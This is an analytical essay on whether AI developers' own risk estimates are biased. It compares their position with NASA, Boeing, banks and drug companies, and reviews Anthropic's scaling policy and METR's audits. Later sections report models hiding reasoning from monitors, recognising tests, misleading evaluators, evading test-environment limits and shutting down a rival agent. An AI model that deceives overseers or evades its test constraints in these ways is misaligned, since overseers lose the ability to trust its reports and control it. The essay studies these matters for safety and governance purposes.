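Companies in a race can also restrain one another if they deal with each other repeatedly. If one company cuts its testing, its rivals can respond by cutting theirs, and that prospect may persuade all of them to keep a common standard. This requires each company to see how carefully the others test and to have enough to lose later, so the restraint weakens if a company believes its next model will settle the race.

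Safety staff can improve a company's judgment more directly by looking for reasons why it may be wrong. In the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked some students to list the weaknesses of their own case before making predictions. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that settled rose from 65% to 96%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to have it but not themselves.

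Such exercises do not always succeed, and the bias that Spamann measured persisted after a simple intervention. A list of weaknesses also has to reach whoever decides on the release. Safety staff whose pay and promotion depend on that person are in much the same position as the auditors whose client was the company.

To find out which forces are stronger, researchers would need to compare the estimates developers recorded before release with what happened afterwards. If rewards for accuracy are stronger, the errors should fall in both directions. If pressure is stronger, the estimates should be too low, and lower still when a rival has just released a better model or when the reviewers own more shares. Researchers would also have to include models that a company decided not to release, because otherwise selection alone could make its estimates look biased, as in the example of the published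 weights.

Even if a company's risk estimates consistently leaned one way, that would not show whether its staff believed them. A developer could test this by adapting the auditor experiment. It would randomly split reviewers into two groups and give both the same results, telling one group that it works for the product team and the other that it works for an outside regulator. It would then collect their estimates privately and offer a substantial reward for accuracy. If the product-team group still gave lower estimates, its members would probably believe them. The test would work best for frequent failures, such as agents deleting the wrong files, because the company could soon compare both groups' estimates with what happened.

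## What happened when other industries assessed their own risks?

Nobody has yet compared a large number of AI developers' risk estimates with what happened afterwards, but researchers have done this in some older industries. NASA, Boeing, large banks and drug companies knew more about their own equipment, loans or products than outsiders did, and they wrote assessments that others relied on.

The space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX are well-known cases because they ended in disaster, so they are poor evidence of how often insiders misjudge a risk. Suppose 100 organizations each run a project with a 1% chance of disaster, and all of them estimate that chance correctly. On average, one will have a disaster. Investigators will find its low estimate and probably a few warnings that nobody acted on, but they won't examine the other 99 organizations, which have similar records. Loans and drug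 trials are better evidence because researchers can count the results whether or not anything went wrong.

### The space shuttle

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

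Estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate of the risk of failure was about 30 times lower than that of NASA's own engineers. Feynman checked these figures against the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so that meant a risk of 1 in 500 per engine, before counting known faults that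 engineers hadn't fixed.

Solid-fuel rockets, the type used as boosters, had a longer record. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people, and relied on their own judgment of the shuttle instead. They wrote that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

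They also had direct warnings about the O-rings, which hot gas had eroded on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. Officials said there was a safety factor of three, because a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion meant the design had failed. The same would be true of a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, even if the bridge was still standing.

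NASA officials treated each safe shuttle flight as evidence that the O-ring erosion was acceptable. But even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the vehicle, the program had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before Challenger was lost on the 25th.

The group that checked the shuttle's flight software also worked for NASA and did much better. An independent team tested each new version as a customer would, looking for faults, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. It had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign that people in the software group were gradually fooling themselves while standards fell, though managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

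Feynman interviewed engineers informally after the accident, so hindsight may have led them to remember being more worried than they had been. But NASA had put its "very close to 1.0" argument in writing in February 1985, and the rocket failures were already on record.

The managers' figure is implausible even allowing for the fact that the shuttle was chosen as an example because of a famous disaster. If the figure had been right, 100 programs like the shuttle would together have had about a 2.5% chance of losing any vehicle in their first 25 flights each. After redesigning the boosters, NASA flew the shuttle another 110 times and lost one more vehicle, Columbia, in 2003, a rate close to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

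It is unclear why the managers' estimate was so low. Feynman suggested that they may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or that they may have sincerely believed the estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a false sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing, and some Boeing employees checked compliance on the FAA's behalf.

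Boeing's analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem within a few seconds and follow a procedure they already knew. On that assumption, Boeing rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic and let MCAS depend on a single sensor. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure. In the crashes, that failure also set off several alarms, so the pilots faced a more confusing situation than the one Boeing had tested.

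Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to the *Final Committee Report* of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the malfunction in a simulator in 2012, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this result with the FAA. It also had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change, because airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training.

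Boeing knew its aircraft, but it wasn't an expert on how a startled crew would behave. An AI developer is in a similar position when it assumes in its assessment that users will notice an agent's mistake and stop it in time.

The regulator, the FAA, had a better estimate but also made a poor decision. After the first crash, it calculated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later.

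Investigators explained how this assessment failed, but not how often such assessments fail. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and nobody has investigated all the assumptions that turned out to be right.

### Why banks provide better evidence

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders take the first losses if borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for that loan, so it had a financial reason to rate the risk as low. The bank also had private information about the borrower.

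This evidence deserves more weight than the two disasters because banks make thousands of these predictions every year, and a year later each borrower has either defaulted or not. Researchers can also compare banks under different amounts of pressure. Most importantly, different banks often lend to the same company, so they are estimating the same number.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German business loans between 2008 and 2012, using a central bank register of exposures of at least €1.5 million. Their main comparison covers the 45 banks that adopted the new rules. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had loans under both the old and new rules. Banks reported default estimates for both groups, but the estimates affected required capital only under the new rules.

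| Did the bank's estimate affect its required capital? | Average estimated chance of default | Actual yearly default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| No | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% |

When the amount of capital banks had to hold depended on their own risk estimates, those estimates were too low in every year of the study. When it didn't, the same banks' estimates were close to the truth in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. An earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), put the average underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

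These averages might differ only because the two groups contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for the same company when it had loans of both kinds in the same year. The estimates that affected capital were still 22% to 29% lower. The recession at the start of the period can't explain this gap, because it would have affected both estimates.

Banks underestimated default rates most where doing so lowered their capital requirements most. Under the Basel formula, a small reduction in the estimated default rate lowers the requirement most when the estimate is already low. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks expected about 0.06% to default in a year, but 0.53% did, almost nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were 1.2 times the prediction. If the banks had used actual default rates,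 they would have needed about €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

Having less capital made the bias worse. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year. Estimates were far too low at banks with capital ratios (capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) below 9.9% and, if anything, too high at banks with ratios above 16.7%.

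Two American studies found the same link with capital. Plosser and Santos (2014) compared estimates from banks that had jointly made the same loan, and found that banks with less capital tended to rate it as safer. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied trading losses. Banks report a daily loss they expect to exceed only rarely, and this figure helps determine their required capital. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the next quarter.

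The German models also show that knowledge and bias can increase together, as they did for the developer's insider who had read every log. Supervisors approved the better-developed models first, and these were better at predicting which borrowers would default. But their estimates also affected how much capital the banks had to hold, and those estimates were too low overall.

Supervisors would have had trouble seeing this coming. Most of the problem came from new loans, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the new rules. In 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Supervisors had checked the models against data from before the estimates affected capital requirements.

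Behn and colleagues believe many of the banks knew the risk was higher than they reported, because the banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, even when lending to the same company. But the interest rates are estimates, available for only a small share of the loans. Behn and colleagues also can't rule out that the low risk estimates came from selection rather than dishonesty. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one makes the loan, only its estimate enters the register, much as only the most optimistic developers publish their weights. Oil companies' internal forecasts and mortgage bankers' own house purchases are more direct evidence of what insiders believed.

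### Banks whose estimates held up

Later European evidence is more favorable to the banks. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, examined loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 45 EU banks between 2017 and 2024. The banks' estimates of the probability of default averaged about 1.5 times the actual default rate and were too high in every year.

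However, individual banks' estimates varied widely around the average, and one bank's caution doesn't protect another bank's creditors. In a typical year, about one bank in ten estimated a default rate that was half the actual rate or less, while about one in ten estimated at least seven times the actual rate.

Casellina and colleagues also tested each bank's risk categories separately, looking for more defaults than chance would explain. A simple test flagged categories containing 16.7% of the money lent. That test treats each default as independent, but businesses often fail together in a bad year, and one bad year often follows another. Allowing for both patterns reduced the figure to about 3%. The simple test's share fell from 23.2% in 2017 to 12.1% in 2024, probably because the data had improved and banks had added larger safety margins.

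These results don't contradict the German ones, because the loans, countries and years were different. Banks also have to estimate the average default rate over the long run, so a few good years will make a correct estimate look too high. Government support during the pandemic may have prevented some defaults too. But the results do show that the bias wasn't always present when banks assessed themselves. By this time, supervisors were collecting predictions and defaults from every bank in a common format.

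Past losses still don't fully determine what a bank reports. The European Banking Authority (EBA) found in its 2026 comparison of banks' models that ten-year default rates explained only part of the variation in the banks' estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the field, that large banks often used their freedom in modeling to reduce the capital they needed, and that they have less of this freedom when their supervisors are more distant.

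### Drug companies' own trials

A drug company chooses which trials to pay for and has often seen unpublished results from earlier ones. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favorable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For side effects, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the review did not establish whether sponsorship made a difference.

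Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received the drug. The bias may enter before or after the trial is run, for example if a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's or doesn't publish a disappointing trial. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

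These ratios compare two groups of studies, and either group could be wrong. Companies may also be good at choosing drugs that work before they pay for a large trial. The bank studies are stronger evidence because they compare each prediction with actual defaults. But the drug review covers many products and doesn't depend on a scandal, and its results are consistent with funders influencing the assessments they pay for. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested that idea more directly.

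### How similar is AI?

AI development has something in common with all four cases. The space shuttle's main engines, for example, were built in a similar way to an AI model. Aircraft engineers usually test materials and parts separately before assembling an engine, but NASA designed and assembled the shuttle's engine all at once. Feynman found that this made its faults expensive to trace and hard to fix. AI developers also train a model as a whole and look for dangerous behavior afterwards. They can run far more tests than NASA could, but they have no equivalent of measuring how far a crack has spread through a turbine blade.

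Like Boeing, AI developers assess their own products while competing with a close rival. But Boeing worked under much stricter oversight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes aviation standards that require companies to document software throughout its life so that authorities can audit it. The paper says leading AI developers' safety practices are often highly opaque. Aviation also has crash investigators who recover flight recorders and publish their findings, which is how the public learned about Boeing's simulator tests.

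Drug companies and AI developers both choose many of the tests that others use to judge their products. But a drug trial measures health directly and compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't, while a test of a model's dangerous abilities doesn't measure harm.

Of the industries considered here, banking has incentives most like those of AI companies. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and they largely decide for themselves whether it has. Rating a model below that level saves a company money and time, as a low default estimate does for a bank. The German evidence suggests that even if such ratings were accurate before, they could become less accurate when more depends on them, and that the bias could be largest at companies short of money.

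AI lacks the record of outcomes that banks have, at least for catastrophic losses. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem even less clear than that of a nuclear accident.

The safest quarter of the German loans shows why a long record matters. It contained about 60,000 yearly loan records. The banks' estimates implied about 36 defaults, but there were about 315, too many to attribute to bad luck. A researcher with only 60 of those records would have had a 73% chance of finding no defaults, even though defaults were almost nine times as common as the banks predicted.

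## If developers are optimistic, why do so many of them call AI dangerous?

German banks' risk estimates were too low when they affected how much capital the banks had to hold. Many people who run or work for AI companies seem inclined to give high estimates instead. They warn publicly that AI could kill huge numbers of people, and their estimates are often higher than outsiders'. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers are too optimistic.

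### What insiders and outsiders estimate

In June 2025, Axios published a list of company leaders' estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. According to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian news report on the list, Elon Musk of xAI put it at 20%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put it at 10% to 25%, and Sundar Pichai of Google called it fairly high.

Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave much lower figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among specialists. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

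This comparison is rough because the executives' figures don't share a deadline or definition, and three famous people are a poor guide to what a typical employee thinks. A fair comparison would require asking random samples of people inside and outside the companies the same question.

Employees' letters cover more people but don't measure probabilities. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google has far more staff than Anthropic, so support was probably more common at Anthropic, but Anthropic also attracts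 people who already worry about AI.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably sign such a letter. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows want to slow progress temporarily, to a rate still much faster than today's. Other employees are more alarmed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

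In November 2026, Axios published warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen sources, who said the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, and others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

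These sources had private information, but they were a small group with a reason to talk to a reporter, and employees who see no problem rarely do. Resignations can bias risk estimates in the other direction. If the most worried people quit, the average estimate among those who remain will fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

Knowing the technology well doesn't always make people fear it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was nonsense.

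### Are the warnings sincere?

The simplest explanation is that worried developers mean what they say and are not optimistic about AI. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers him mostly honest and points out that he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any. But sincere estimates can still be wrong. If people join a company because they fear AI, its staff may overestimate the danger, just as a staff of enthusiasts would underestimate it.

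Others suspect that the warnings are good for business. Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the July letter made the same charge, known as regulatory capture, and asked why an industry that could stop by itself was asking Washington to stop it.

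Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to list dangers in their prospectuses, whatever their managers believe.

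One test of this explanation is whether companies act on their warnings even when doing so loses them money. When Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, criticized Anthropic's record, Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Its filters for dangerous biology block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own looser filters. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

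Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange, accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's own list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

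Self-interest may explain why executives favor particular remedies, but it doesn't explain the staff warnings nearly as well. An anonymous employee who tells a reporter that her company can't control its next model gains no publicity and makes the product harder to sell. A warning can also be both profitable and true, so we can't judge the size of the danger from the motive alone.

### Dangerous in general, safe in our hands

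A developer can be pessimistic about AI and still too optimistic about its own model. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 88% of a group of American students considered themselves safer than the group's median driver. This is an example of the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to rate themselves above the middle of their group. Those students could have estimated national road deaths accurately and still underestimated their own chance of a crash.

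Suppose an AI executive thinks there is an 80% chance that the whole industry will adopt her company's safety methods, which would leave a 1% risk of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a careless company will set the pace instead, with a 60% risk. Her overall estimate is 12.8%, which would sound alarming in an interview. If the true risk under her own methods were 5%, the overall figure would rise only to 16%. Her estimate for AI as a whole would be nearly right, but she would be choosing her company's precautions based on an estimate of its own risk that was five times too low.

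Amodei's essays show how a person can be optimistic about AI and still call it dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risks depend on how companies build it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also thinks Anthropic can make AI safer overall than it would be without the company.

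Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes this as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious company sets the culture. Amodei rejects part of that description. He says the aim is to show by example that responsible practices are possible, then let competition for staff and customers spread them. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead.

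Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company could beat all its competitors on safety and still be much too dangerous.

Some insiders don't make an exception for their own company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The staff who spoke to Axios in November were also worried about their own employers' models. This kind of optimism may therefore be more common among the people who approve a release than among those who run the tests, as it was at NASA.

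Researchers could test whether developers are more optimistic about their own company than about others without waiting for a disaster. They could ask staff at five companies to estimate the chance of a serious accident in the next year at their own company and at each of the other four. If the answers averaged 2% for people's own companies and 6% for the others, at least one average would have to be wrong, because both describe the same five companies. The lower figure might be right, since staff have private information about their own company, but the gap would show outsiders what to investigate. Developers' ratings of their own models in published risk reports are also better evidence on this question than their forecasts for AI as a whole.

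### When the estimate is right and the company goes ahead anyway

Like the start-up in the hospital example, a company can judge the danger correctly and still take too much risk because it couldn't pay for most of the harm. Suppose it can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, and the model's benefits to everyone else are too small to make up the difference. But the company is worth only $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, which is less than it would earn.

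The table compares this company with two others. One could pay for the whole disaster but estimates its probability at a tenth of the true value. The other has both problems.

| Company | Chance it believes | Loss it would bear | Loss it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, pays a tenth | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Optimistic, pays in full | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Optimistic, pays a tenth | 0.5% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

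All three companies release the model because each expects to lose less than the $10 billion it would earn. Better information would stop the second company, because it would then expect to lose $50 billion. It wouldn't stop the first, which already has the right figure. Insurance for the full trillion dollars, at a price that reflected the true risk, would stop the first company, though insurers might not sell it.

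The third company is the hardest to stop because it would hold back only if it both learned the true risk and had to pay for all the harm from its own funds. If it learned the true risk but could still lose only $100 billion, it would expect to lose $5 billion and would go ahead. If it had to pay for all the harm but kept its mistaken belief, it would again expect to lose $5 billion and would go ahead.

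A company that cares about the whole world might also release a risky model if it expected a less careful rival to release one anyway. Suppose the first company to release takes the market, so only one model will be released. The careful company's model carries a 5% risk of disaster, and its rival's carries 6%. If the rival is certain to proceed, holding back raises the risk by one percentage point. Both companies might prefer that neither release a model, but neither will stop alone. More accurate risk estimates wouldn't help, because they need a rule that binds both.

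The argument depends heavily on how likely the rival is to proceed. Holding back is safer if that chance is below about 83%. At 70%, for example, it lowers the overall risk from 5% to 4.2%. And if the first company's model is as dangerous as its rival's, holding back can never increase the risk. A company can accept the argument without being biased, but an optimistic one will accept it too often, because it only has to overrate its own safeguards or its rival's determination a little to be convinced.

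### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic made this argument openly in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original 2023 policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. That commitment applied whatever other companies did.

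Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

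Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can do the same. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment. By July 2026, it had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

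Rivals were one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also writes in its announcement that its capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. It also expected that one company might be unable to build some later safeguards without government help.

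That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) extended the argument to countries. Amodei wrote that holding back from AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that rushing it would be reckless. He had become convinced that companies should slow down because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

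He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. A company that judged the risks accurately in the rival example would do roughly the same, because it could let others inspect its work with little risk to its lead but would gain nothing by slowing down alone.

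Karpf doubts that even this step would restrain anyone. He argues that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and that evaluators without government backing would either be outmatched by the company's staff or end up applying for jobs there. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good for the companies and countries doing it, even from a selfish point of view. In the rival example, both companies assume that someone will release the model. If its dangers would also ruin whoever released it, a rival that understood them might prefer to wait, so warning that rival could do more good than trying to release the model first.

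Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. In the November essay he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise protects the public only if the company recognizes the danger in time, and it has a strong commercial reason to keep believing that its safeguards will work.

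## How have AI developers' risk assessments fared when outsiders checked them?

Anthropic's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely depends on how well the company judges its own models. Outsiders have checked some of its judgments. The most detailed checks come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, usually after seeing evidence that isn't public, and it has also studied OpenAI, Google and Meta. Incidents can also reveal that a company misjudged its safeguards.

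### Agreement on the rating, doubts about the reasons

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers risks from misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on such aims in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

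METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had read unredacted drafts, interviewed key employees and obtained written answers to its questions. Its main objection was to the claim that the model Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on bad aims "instinctively", without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch. It therefore considered some of Anthropic's conclusions overconfident, but not by enough to change the rating. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report.

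In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR assessed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found more of the reasoning weak. Anthropic had placed the model in artificial scenarios and seen no sign of dangerous goals. METR expected the model to recognize many of these scenarios as tests, so its good behavior there was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. METR was also unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers.

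METR's other major objection was that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to estimate the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. METR didn't think the survey would reliably catch new and worrying abilities. In May, METR found the same weakness in another Anthropic report, on the danger of AI automating AI research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer establish a useful upper limit on its abilities, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

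If one employee in ten had seen the model do something alarming, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. A larger sample would make that less likely, but it wouldn't reduce any bias the employees shared.

Some of METR's doubts came from missing information. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and its answers led METR to drop one objection and treat others as less serious. A reviewer who had read only the public report would have overestimated its faults.

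### From "very low" to "low"

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report covered the company's newest frontier model, Mythos 5, and an unreleased one called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as the more capable of the two.

A Japanese trade article, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, attributes Anthropic's decision to raise its risk assessment by one level to how Mythos 5 behaved in tests. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In an experiment where several agents competed for resources, it shut down a rival agent. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also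 conceded that models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, a possibility METR had raised in March.

The old rating may have been accurate when it was published, because the August report covered more capable models. The change shows that Anthropic was willing to raise a published rating of its own product about three months before it planned to sell shares to the public.

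METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

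### A speed-up of almost two

The clearest disagreement was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic has therefore set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains.

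In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the unpublished version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

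METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

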